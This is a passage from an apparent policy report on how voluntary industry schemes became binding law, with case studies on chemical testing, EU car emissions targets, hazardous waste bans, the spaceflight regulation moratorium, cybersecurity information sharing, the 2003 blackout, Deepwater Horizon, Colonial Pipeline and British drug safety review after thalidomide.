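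The Challenge was a sensible choice under the 1976 law, and its results were a good reason to change that law. But according to Denison, the trade association was arguing by 2007 that "the chemical data gap has been closed", even though about half of the sponsored chemicals lacked final data. Congress did not reform section 4 until 2016.

### A voluntary scheme for nanomaterials

In January 2008 EPA started another voluntary scheme, the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which asked companies to report what they knew about materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. By the end of that year, about 30 companies and trade associations had submitted information, and only four companies had agreed to help develop new test data. In its interim report of January 2009, EPA estimated that companies had left out about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market.

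In 2017 the agency issued a rule requiring manufacturers to report production, uses, exposure and existing safety data for many of these materials. It used a separate reporting power, so it did not have to make the findings that section 4 requires. The rule did not require new tests, so only the reporting part of the voluntary scheme became mandatory, and that took nine years.

### Test orders since 2016

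The 2016 reform, known as the Lautenberg Act, lets EPA order companies to test chemicals without first writing a regulation. EPA can still base an order on a possible unreasonable risk, but it can also order tests to support its review of a new chemical or its risk evaluation of an existing one. This removes much of the circularity in the old law, because once an evaluation is under way, EPA can order a test to fill a gap in the data.

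EPA has used this power sparingly. In January 2021 it issued orders for nine high-priority chemicals. Later that year it published a strategy for testing PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The strategy listed 24 candidates for the first phase, but EPA has issued orders for only a handful. In 2024 it projected about 14 orders a year through fiscal year 2026. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA issued none in 2025, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) dates the most recent order to October 2024.

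Issuing an order still takes EPA a lot of work. It has to design the tests, estimate their cost, find every company that makes the chemical, and resolve confidentiality claims before naming those companies publicly. Companies can also challenge an order in court. A federal appeals court threw out a 2022 order on 1,1,2-trichloroethane, ruling that EPA must provide evidence that it considered the relative costs of different test methods and whether laboratories could carry them out. Industry commenters argued that seven other 2022 orders had similar faults, according to Bergeson & Campbell.

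These difficulties help explain why orders are slow, but EPA faced most of them before October 2024 and still issued some. Its priorities or resources have probably changed too. In December 2024 it designated five more chemicals as high priority, which could lead to new orders. Beveridge & Diamond considers that unlikely until companies submit their existing studies under a separate reporting rule. EPA has extended the deadline for those reports to 2027.

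## Writing triggers, deadlines and sunset clauses in advance

Legislators and regulators can decide in advance when a voluntary phase will end and what will replace it. British ministers did part of this in the 1960s when they declared their voluntary drug safety committee an interim scheme. The chemical testing Challenge had a 2004 deadline, but nothing followed automatically when many sponsors missed it.

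The main choice is what the law will be on the chosen date if nobody does anything. Passing a law takes time and votes, so whoever prefers that outcome has an advantage. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen noted that supporters of a temporary law, unlike those of a permanent one, have to win again each time it is due to expire. Gersen still favoured temporary laws for some problems, such as newly recognised risks, because legislators know more by the time they decide again.

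### The European carmakers' target

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, a reduction of about 25 per cent according to CORDIS's *Agreement on CO2 emissions from cars*. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same figure for 2009. The European Commission recognised the European association's promise in its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions*, and said it would propose a law if the carmakers fell short.

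This default favoured the carmakers. The Commission can only propose laws, which the European Parliament and the member governments then have to pass, so if nobody acted after the target date, there would be no limit. The target was also an average for the whole association, so no carmaker had a target of its own and each could hope that the others would do the work.

The yearly averages for all new cars in the EU, which DieselNet's *EU* lists, came down slowly at first.

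| Year | Average for new cars (g/km) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 167.2 |
| 2003 | 165.5 |
| 2004 | 163.4 |
| 2005 | 162.4 |
| 2006 | 161.3 |
| 2007 | 158.7 |
| 2008 | 153.6 |
| 2009 | 145.7 |

Between 2002 and 2006 the average fell by about 1.5 grams a year. To reach 140 grams by 2008, it would have had to fall by more than 10 grams in each of the next two years. The Commission announced in February 2007, before the deadline, that it would legislate, and it published its proposal that December (European Commission 2007). It could act early because it had an average for each year as well as a final target.

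All three associations missed their targets. The official average for 2008 was 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). In earlier reports, officials had lowered the figures by 0.7 per cent because the test procedure had changed since the carmakers made their promises, but that correction is only about one gram. The average had fallen by roughly 70 per cent of the promised amount. It is unclear how much of that reduction the agreement caused, since fuel prices and taxes were also pushing buyers towards more efficient cars.

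In Regulation 443/2009, the European Union (2009) replaced the agreements with a binding average of 130 grams. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay a charge for every gram above it. The Commission had wanted the limit to cover all new cars from 2012, but the Parliament and the governments agreed to phase it in, and it did not cover all of them until 2015, seven years after the missed deadline. The EU kept its promise to legislate, but carmakers had little reason to fear the deadline itself.

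### Automatic bans on burying hazardous waste

In the early 1980s many members of Congress thought EPA was either unable or unwilling to write the hazardous waste rules they had asked for. U.S. Congress' *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* (1984) therefore applied hammer clauses to landfills and other forms of land disposal. Congress sorted hazardous wastes into groups and, for each group, set a date by which EPA had to decide how companies must treat the waste before burying it. If EPA had set no standard for a waste by the last of these dates, the statute provided that the waste "shall be prohibited from land disposal".

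EPA issued a rule by all five dates. The rules appear in EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

| Wastes | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Rule issued the day before |
| Wastes that California already restricted | 8 July 1987 | Rule issued on time |
| First third of the other wastes | 8 August 1988 | Rule on time, but without standards for some wastes |
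| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Rule on time, but without standards for some wastes |
| Last third and those left over | 8 May 1990 | Rule issued on time |

It also met the separate deadline for smaller waste producers with a week to spare.

Congress had written a milder fallback, which lawyers called the "soft hammer", for the wastes that EPA left out in 1988 and 1989. A company could keep using a landfill if the site met stricter technical requirements and the company certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. That option ended in May 1990, when the full ban would have applied.

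The same statute also gave EPA six months to set a treatment standard for each new hazardous waste it identified after 1984, but no ban followed if the agency was late. EPA fell behind, an environmental group sued, and the agency worked through the backlog under a court-approved schedule, in rules issued between 1992 and 1998. The agency, the statute and the type of rule were the same, so the automatic ban probably explains much of the difference. It does not explain all of it, because staff rushing to meet the deadlines with bans attached had less time for the others.

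Companies usually benefit when a regulator runs late, but under the hammer clauses a late rule would have left them with waste they could not legally bury. This gave them a reason to want EPA to finish on time. EPA officials also had a reason, because a total ban would have been hard to administer and they would have taken the blame for it.

The speed caused problems. According to *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, an encyclopedia entry, more than 50 of the law's 70 or so major provisions required EPA to act within a year. EPA (1984) remarked on the "numerous tight deadlines" when the president signed the bill. The agency had planned to consider the risk each waste posed, but it settled on requiring the best proven treatment technology, which was quicker to work out and sometimes stricter than the risk warranted. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the 1990 rule,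 and EPA had to rewrite them.

### The ban on rules for spaceflight passengers

The American ban on safety rules for spaceflight passengers has a sunset clause, like the proposed freeze on state AI laws, but the ban has lasted more than 20 years.

In 2004 companies were preparing to sell trips to space, and Congress wanted them to gain experience before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote rules to protect the people on board. The FAA could still protect the public on the ground. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and tell them that the government had not certified the vehicle as safe. But for eight years, the agency could restrict a design or an operating practice only if it had already caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed flight, or had contributed to an event with a high risk of one. Congress called this the learning period and has since extended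 it eight times, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

| Law signed | FAA may propose general rules from |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2004 (original ban) | 23 December 2012 |
| 14 February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| 30 September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| 25 November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| 30 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| 26 December 2023 | 9 March 2024 |
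| 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| 16 May 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| 23 December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) gives the ban's first end date as 1 October 2012, but the statute set it at eight years after enactment, which was 23 December 2012. Going by the dates in the Code, the ban also lapsed for five days in May 2024, far too short for the FAA to propose anything. The ban was originally set to last eight years, but will have lasted 23 by its present end date of 1 January 2028, which FAA's *Human Space Flight* confirms.

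If Congress had done nothing, the FAA would have gained the power to regulate, so the default formally worked against the companies. But an extension needed only a new date in a larger bill that Congress was going to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill in December 2024. The companies cared a great deal about getting an extension, and probably no group on the other side cared as much, since few people had flown as passengers. The end of the ban was also a mild threat, because it would only let the FAA begin proposing rules. In 2023 the agency expected to need about five years from the first meetings of an advisory committee to a final rule, including 18 months for the committee's work. If it starts drafting in 2028 on a similar timetable, companies will probably not face binding rules until the early 2030s.

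Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who has defended sunset clauses as a way to regulate new technology, argued in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that they need a proper evaluation before the end date. Congress ordered such an evaluation of this ban in 2015, when it asked the FAA for measures of the industry's readiness for regulation and required an independent review. The RAND Corporation carried out the review and recommended in April 2023 that Congress let the ban expire. That September, the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for regulation. Congress then extended the ban five times in 15 months.

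The statute did not tie the end of the ban to the reviewers' findings. The FAA's readiness measures did not help much either, because RAND found them too vague to measure and the agency had set no target values. An industry advisory committee thought regulation should wait until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades".

RAND also found no sign that the ban itself had helped companies agree on voluntary standards. The advisory committee called the industry's use of published safety standards "minimal". The FAA suspected that the lack of regulation was part of the reason, since companies had little need to agree on standards that no rule would refer to.

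The exception for accidents has had no effect so far. In 2014 a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up during a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. The accident met the statute's conditions, but the FAA issued no new rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, did not recommend any. The exception allows the FAA to issue rules after an accident but does not require it to.

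The companies' case for waiting is reasonable in parts, but their record is too short to show that the vehicles are safe. No passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight by May 2025, after 51 missions, but one of the 36 suborbital flights among them ended in a fatal accident, a rate that would be unacceptable for an airline. A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and slow down technology that would make flights safer. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* reports that the FAA's advisory group of industry representatives and other experts agreed in April 2025 that the existing arrangements suited an industry that "remains in an early development phase".

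### Legal protection that expires

A company that spots a hacking attempt can help others by sharing the technical details, but its lawyers may worry about lawsuits, antitrust claims or public disclosure of what it shares. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed many of those risks and kept sharing voluntary. The U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019) gives the law's end date as 30 September 2025. Anything companies had shared before then would stay protected.

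Congress let the date pass during a dispute over government funding. The protections lapsed for six weeks, until 12 November, when the law that reopened the government restored them through 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). They lapsed again at the end of January and were restored four days later. That renewal ran to 30 September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill has since extended the protections to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

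Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* repeated a former defence official's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight" after the first lapse. A year later, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks, had not seen "too much change". Those members were already committed to sharing, however. The alliance's head thought the uncertainty might have put off newcomers, and companies that never started sharing are hard to count. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) similarly argues that a company cannot build a long-term system for lawful sharing around a protection that may be gone in a few months.

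Hardly anyone in this dispute wants the law to end. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge of it, has blocked a long renewal unless Congress also restricts officials' contacts with social media companies. The administration wants a simple extension. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked for ten more years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. The end date gives Paul bargaining power because so many others would lose if the law expired. If the law had been permanent, he would have had to find the votes for the social media provision separately.

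An expiry of this kind also leaves sharing voluntary. Companies lose their protection, so the government is likely to receive less information than before. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) mentions that Congress could require some companies, such as cybersecurity firms or hospitals, to share. In a separate 2022 law, Congress already required certain companies to report incidents after they happen. To make the 2015 scheme mandatory, its drafters could have made the protection permanent and set a date from which companies had to share.

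### Objections to automatic triggers

Legislators who write a trigger in advance have to rely on what they know at the time, which may be very little. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, complained that much of the hazardous waste statute read like agency regulations, down to particular control technologies. If Congress gets such a detail wrong, it has to pass another statute to correct it, because the regulator cannot. This matters more in an industry whose products change every year. The SpaceX executive's warning about freezing the industry would be stronger against a rule Congress wrote in 2004 to take effect in 2012 than against one the FAA writes after watching the flights.

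Congress partly dealt with this in 1984 by allowing limited delays. EPA could postpone a ban on a waste for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat it. EPA could also give a company one more year, renewable once, if the company had a binding contract for treatment or other disposal capacity but could not have it ready in time. Both kinds of delay required evidence and had a maximum length. By contrast, Congress has extended the spaceflight ban without having to show whether the industry was ready, and it can do so any number of times.

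Another weakness of numerical targets is that firms can meet them without solving the problem. The European target depended on a laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found in *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) that the gap between new cars' official and on-road emissions grew from about 9 per cent in 2001 to about 40 per cent in 2015. Part of the improvement in the official figures was therefore not real, and the gap kept growing after the limit became law. A target for one pollutant can also make another worse. Carmakers sold more diesels, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than comparable petrol cars but more of the nitrogen oxides that pollute city air.

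Companies can also meet a target by luck. The European average fell by almost 8 grams in 2009, the largest drop in the series, and DieselNet attributes part of it to the recession. If the carmakers had been a little closer to 140 grams that year, the recession could have helped them meet the target and avoid a law. Officials can reduce this risk by averaging results over several years and checking them outside the laboratory, though both make the trigger slower and easier to dispute.

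The default also can't be too harsh. If it would do serious damage, firms may expect legislators to postpone it and so have little reason to prepare. The landfill bans avoided this problem because EPA could remove the threat by finishing its own rule, which was easier than getting a new statute through Congress. Only Congress could change what would happen when the spaceflight ban and the 2015 information-sharing Act expired, so those who wanted a different outcome had to seek it there. The companies that opposed spaceflight rules were well placed to get their way in Congress, and a single committee chair has been able to hold up the Act's renewal.

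## Legislating after an accident: power grids, offshore drilling and pipelines

Few voluntary schemes have a written trigger for becoming mandatory, and the push for change often comes from an accident instead. An accident can bring a subject to legislators' attention overnight, but it doesn't create a bill, the votes to pass it or a regulator with the power to act. After the three accidents described here, binding rules took between three weeks and nearly four years to arrive, and the quickest followed the least harmful accident.

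### Why many disasters change no law

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that American policy changes when three things come together: officials are paying attention to a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and politicians have a motive to adopt it. He called the short period in which someone can join them a policy window. A good proposal takes years to develop, while officials' attention can move on quickly. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's warning that once a window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". People who want a law therefore draft it early and wait for a problem it can solve. The American drug bill that passed in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, was already before Congress when the news broke.

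Researchers often apply the theory loosely, according to several reviews of the field discussed in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis. A historian can say after any new law that a policy window had been open, so disasters that changed no law are a better test of the theory.

In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomas Birkland, who has studied focusing events since the 1990s, lists disasters that each triggered policy change, including California's Northridge earthquake of 1994. He adds that only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had as much influence on state policy. Damage alone can't explain the difference, since hurricanes also cause enormous losses. One of Birkland's explanations is that earthquakes have an organised community of scientists and engineers who propose policies, while hurricanes had few such advocates. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019),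 in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, likewise conclude that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the number and severity of floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries in 2007–2011 with later changes in each country's disaster policy. It found no general association. Chile and Japan had both suffered unusually severe disasters by their own standards, yet Chile reported large improvements and Japan almost none. The result weakens the assumption that a bigger disaster produces a bigger response, but it may not carry over to rules for companies, because governments scored their own progress and the study concerned public preparedness.

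### The 2003 blackout and the American power grid

After a 1965 blackout across the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up a national council in 1968 to write voluntary reliability criteria. The council later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Utilities had good reason to cooperate, because a failure on one company's lines can spread to its neighbours. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), the early scheme relied entirely on peer pressure and this mutual self-interest.

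In the 1990s power companies began to compete with one another, so peer pressure looked less dependable. NERC's own expert panel and a federal task force both concluded that the standards had to become mandatory. On 1 February 1999 NERC's board approved draft legislation under which an industry body would write and enforce the standards, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The main associations of private, public and cooperative utilities supported it, as did large industrial customers and the energy trader Enron. Sponsors put it into several bills, but none passed.

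By 12 August 2003, the House and the Senate had each passed an energy bill that would create the new reliability organisation (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Two days later the grid failed across eight states and part of Canada, cutting off power to more than 50 million people and costing about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout.

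The bill still failed, even though legislators now had public attention, an agreed text and an industry that wanted the law. The House approved the final version in November 2003. In the Senate, the vote to end debate was 57 to 40, three short of the 60 supporters needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Electricity Provisions in the Conference Report on H.R. 6*. The reliability section was one part of a huge energy bill, and much of the opposition concerned a provision to shield makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits. A dispute about something else blocked a widely supported measure, as has happened with the cybersecurity law whose renewal a Senate committee chair has held up.

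Congress tried again in 2005 with the Energy Policy Act, which contained the 1999 text almost word for word. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Provisions in House-Passed H.R. 6, 109th Congress* gives the final votes as 275 to 156 in the House and 74 to 26 in the Senate. The president signed the act on 8 August.

Utilities still had no enforceable standards. FERC had to write its own regulations, and it formally gave NERC the new role in July 2006. FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007. According to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*, they took effect on 4 June and companies could face sanctions from 18 June, three years and ten months after the blackout. NERC's president, Rick Sergel, said in ElectricNet (2007) that voluntary guidelines "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough".

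First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, credit the blackout with creating the political momentum for the law. The blackout's effect is hard to judge because both chambers had voted for a reliability organisation before it happened. It may mainly have sustained support for the idea after the defeat of November 2003. The 1965 blackout had produced only the voluntary council, and two large outages in the western states in 1996 had led to studies and proposals but no statute.

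The grid law has since become a model for proposed regulation of water utilities. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* describes a House bill that would create a similar standards body for them, while a rival bill would give the Environmental Protection Agency direct authority. Both bills were before Congress in August 2026, after water utilities in at least seven states had reported cyber incidents that summer.

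### Deepwater Horizon and offshore safety management

In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated drilling in American federal waters, suggested requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management programme. This is a written system for identifying hazards, maintaining equipment, training workers and checking the risks of any change before making it. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, responded in 1993 with a voluntary version, Recommended Practice 75. The agency encouraged companies to adopt it and held off on making such programmes mandatory.

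In June 2009 the agency proposed to make four parts of the practice mandatory: hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment maintenance and the management of changes. Many companies objected. In September BP told the agency that it did not support such extensive and prescriptive regulations, and that the industry's safety record showed its voluntary programmes were working.

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon rig and exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The agency, by then under a new name and new management, published its final rule on 15 October. The rule made all of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory instead of only four parts. It took effect on 15 November, almost seven months after the explosion, and companies had another year to comply.

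The agency could issue a binding rule this quickly because the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953 already gave the Interior Department power over safety in federal waters. The agency had also written a proposal and taken public comments on it, which are the slowest steps of American rule-making. Congress had to start by finding votes, and it passed no safety statute in response to the disaster. The House passed an offshore safety bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it.

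It is doubtful that the safety management rule would have prevented the disaster. BP already had its own safety management system, and the direct causes included a faulty cement seal at the bottom of the well and a pressure test the crew misread. A separate emergency rule in October 2010 dealt with cementing, well design and the equipment meant to close off a blown-out well. The explosion gave the agency the political support to finish the safety management rule, which it had written for more general reasons. In 2013 the regulator strengthened that rule by giving every worker authority to stop dangerous work and by requiring accredited outsiders to lead the audits.

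### Colonial Pipeline and the security directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees the security of American pipelines. Before 2021, its cybersecurity guidelines for pipeline companies were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that TSA did not track how many companies followed them, and that critics found the approach unenforceable and its results uneven.

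On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline discovered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on its business computers. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. For about a week no fuel moved through 5,500 miles of pipe serving the East Coast, and drivers queued for petrol in several states.

A TSA directive took effect on 28 May, three weeks after the attack. Operators of critical pipelines had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to the government within 12 hours, and check their practices against guidelines that had until then been voluntary. In July a second directive required specific technical measures against ransomware and other attacks. TSA used an emergency power in its 2001 founding statute to issue the directives without first asking for public comments. Such directives lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials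 ratifies them.

Operators objected to the July directive in particular. ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators* reports that oil and gas groups complained that it ignored differences in how pipelines run and use technology. In July 2022, TSA rewrote the directive to require certain security results but let companies propose how to achieve them. That year it also extended the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours. SecurityWeek reports that a later update kept the flexible approach and required companies to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans each year.

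These directives are temporary, and TSA has kept them in force by reissuing them. The July 2024 version extended the technical requirements for one more year, and the board ratified it that August (Department of Homeland Security, 2025). By September 2025, the security company Dragos (2025) was explaining another version to its customers. TSA has issued more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways since the attack.

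A permanent rule has taken much longer. TSA asked for early comments in 2022 and published its proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, in November 2024. It would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipeline systems, 73 freight railways and 71 bus companies. Pipeline and rail operators in the higher-risk group would need a TSA-approved security programme, with a yearly evaluation and independent assessors, while bus companies would only have to report incidents. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. In June 2026, five years after the attack, the rule was still not final, and the Congressional Research Service thought the administration's push for deregulation could delay it further.

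Two other sets of rules followed the same attack. The Coast Guard used its existing authority over port and ship security to write a cybersecurity rule, which took effect in July 2025. Congress had to pass a new law to require incident reports from companies in all 16 sectors that the government considers critical. It did so in March 2022, ten months after the attack, but left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed its October 2025 deadline. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gave September as the new target, and at the end of that month Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported that companies were still waiting.

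### What explains the speed

| Accident and rule | Existing draft | Existing legal power | Time to a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout: grid standards | Voluntary standards; agreed bill text from 1999 | None to enforce them | 3 years 10 months |
| Deepwater Horizon: safety management | Industry practice from 1993; proposed rule from 2009 | Ordinary rule-making | 7 months, plus a year to comply |
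| Colonial: pipeline directives | Voluntary guidelines | Emergency orders | 3 weeks |
| Colonial: permanent pipeline rule | Voluntary guidelines | Ordinary rule-making | Not final after 5 years |
| Colonial: port and shipping rule | Coast Guard guidance | Ordinary rule-making | 4 years 2 months |
| Colonial: reporting in all critical sectors | A federal commission's recommendation from 2020 | None until March 2022 | Not final after more than 5 years |

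In the three main conversions, greater harm did not bring faster rules. The Colonial attack led to the fastest rule, though it killed no one and stopped one company's pipeline for only a week, while the blackout affected more than 50 million people and led to the slowest. Size may matter in other ways. An accident that nobody notices will not produce a law, and a criminal attack on fuel supplies may have alarmed officials more than the harm alone would suggest.

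The speed of each response matches the agency's existing legal power much more closely. TSA could issue orders without consultation and did so within weeks. The offshore regulator could write rules through the ordinary process, which took months. FERC had no power to enforce reliability standards. Congress took two years to grant it that power, and FERC took almost two more to put the law into effect.

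All three conversions started from an existing text, so having one can't explain why some were faster than others. Comparing the offshore rule with TSA's permanent pipeline rule gives better evidence of whether a more advanced draft helps. Both agencies had ordinary rule-making power when the accidents happened. The offshore regulator already had a formal proposal that had been through public comment, and it finished in seven months. TSA had only guidelines and took three and a half years to publish a proposal. TSA's temporary directives complicate the comparison, because the agency could keep renewing them and so had much less reason to hurry the permanent rule.

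These cases are limited evidence. Three conversions can be ranked in six ways, so a factor with no effect on speed would still match the order one time in six. With three unrelated factors of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is about 42 per cent. The accidents also happened in different industries and under different presidents, and the additional Colonial rules are not independent cases, since they all followed one attack. More seriously, all three main cases ended in binding rules, so they can't show how often a prepared draft and an accident lead to one. The Senate vote of November 2003 shows that a draft and an accident are sometimes not enough.

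### Writing rules for the last accident

Critics argue that laws passed after accidents address the most recent disaster and neglect the next one. Birkland's 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster* distinguishes learning from policy change because a government can pass a new law without understanding what went wrong.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates disaster relief, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks gave little reason for this move, because emergency services had responded reasonably well. The new focus on terrorism left the country less able to deal with natural disasters, and Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the system in 2005. Birkland also notes that the agency had begun to decline before the attacks,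 so the reorganisation was only part of the problem.

The pipeline revisions support a narrower version of the objection. Within weeks of one company's ransomware attack, TSA wrote detailed technical requirements and applied them to operators with very different equipment. A year later it replaced many of those details with goals. Operators mostly complained that one set of instructions could not suit every pipeline. That problem came from hurried drafting and could have followed any accident. TSA also soon issued similar directives for railways, which had suffered no comparable attack.

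Drafting before an accident avoids some of this, because drafters can consider a history of failures and have time to hear objections. But the resulting text may do little about the accident that gets it adopted, as the offshore rule showed. Another approach is to issue a short emergency order, followed by a slower permanent rule. Because the pipeline directives expired each year, TSA had to revisit them, and it could correct its mistakes without going back to Congress. The permanent rule gave operators a chance to raise problems before it bound them. Livesay (2024), in *TSA official*, reported that operators' worries about how the government would handle sensitive company information had strongly influenced what the proposal would require them to submit.

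## Turning voluntary review before sale into a licence: medicines and genetically modified foods

Power grids, offshore drilling and pipelines already had voluntary schemes when accidents exposed their limits, but British ministers created one for medicines in 1963 in response to the thalidomide disaster. Under that scheme, drug companies submitted new products to a committee of doctors before selling them. In 1968 Parliament passed a law to replace it with compulsory licensing, even though companies were cooperating fully. In the United States, companies have submitted genetically modified foods for review under a scheme that is still voluntary in 2026. Reviewers in both countries relied on the companies' own data, unlike the government bodies that now test AI models themselves.

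### A voluntary scheme after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects, including missing limbs, when women took it during pregnancy. These effects became known in November 1961. Britain controlled a few groups of drugs at the time, such as opiates and antibiotics, but a company could decide for itself whether to sell most new medicines.

In March 1962 the MP Joyce Butler asked the health minister what he was doing to get new drugs independently checked, and mentioned 40 abnormal births. The minister replied that he had no powers to do this. Butler later recalled that no other MP reacted, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The harm was already serious but was not yet a focusing event, and public interest grew only after a BBC television programme repeated the question a few days later.

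Pressure for some kind of control then grew quickly. In November 1962 the MP Maurice Edelman called for a central licensing agency, free from commercial pressure and perhaps on American lines (Hansard (1962)). In January 1963 the Labour MP Kenneth Robinson pointed out in the Commons that many bodies representing doctors and the drug industry now favoured an independent committee on drug testing (Hansard (1963)).

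A group of medical advisers under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead recommended such a committee, without legal powers, and the government accepted the plan on 4 April 1963. Two of the advisers, Sir Hugh Linstead and a Mr Grosset, dissented. They thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need and wanted a comprehensive change in drug law. The government replied (Hansard, 1963) that it was already reviewing the law with a view to legislation, but that legislating on such a large subject was "bound to take time" and it did not want action on safety to wait. It also denied that a voluntary scheme would be ineffective.

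Six days later the dissenters' supporters argued their case in the House of Lords. Baroness Summerskill said the Pharmaceutical Society, the pharmacists' professional body, thought the plan had so many loopholes that it would put Britain back where it was before thalidomide. Lord Taylor said careful companies would pay for proper tests while competitors that "do not bother to test their drugs properly" would not. The government's spokesman replied that Summerskill had been complaining about delay, and that waiting for a law would cause more (Hansard (1963)).

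### How the Dunlop committee worked

The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work on 1 January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a former professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh. It had no legal powers, but the industry's two trade associations promised that their members would seek its advice before starting clinical trials or marketing a new drug, and would follow that advice (Hartley and Maynard, 1982, *The Costs and Benefits of Regulating New Product Development in the UK*). If every company kept this promise, the committee could stop a drug as effectively as a licensing body could.

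A company normally went to the committee twice. Before a clinical trial, it submitted data on the drug's chemistry, its effects on the body and its toxicity in animals. If the committee was satisfied, the trial could go ahead, and the company returned with the human results before selling the drug. The second decision took under three months on average, according to The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970). The committee also collected reports of harm from drugs already in use.

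The committee's members were mostly practising doctors who served part-time. A small full-time staff of doctors and pharmacists did much of the daily work, and most of the doctors on the staff had worked in industry. If the staff saw a problem with a submission, they telephoned the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting and sending an official letter. Wilson explained in *Living with Drugs*, a 1966 magazine article, that the committee formally rejected few drugs because a company that could not produce enough evidence usually withdrew its submission. A count of refusals would therefore understate the committee's influence.

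The committee received 602 submissions in 1964 and 848 in 1969. In the 1968 debate the Conservative MP Maurice Macmillan compared its record with that of the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The British committee had 25 staff and took about three months over a major submission. The FDA's Bureau of Medicine had 608 staff, handled 500 submissions in 1964 and usually took two to three years. Macmillan was not certain of the figures, and they are not directly comparable. British totals included requests to start clinical trials as well as to market drugs, and American reviewers had to decide whether a drug worked as well as whether it was safe. Even so, those differences do not easily explain such a large gap.

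Companies also followed the committee's advice about drugs already on sale. Sir Keith Joseph, the minister responsible for health, said in 1972 that companies had accepted every recommendation made by the committee and its statutory successor over the previous five years. These recommendations covered restrictions on sale, label warnings and changes to the conditions a drug was meant to treat (Hansard (1972)). Neither committee had formally asked a company to withdraw a product completely in that time, so the record did not include the most expensive kind of request. Companies did withdraw some products after informal talks with the staff.

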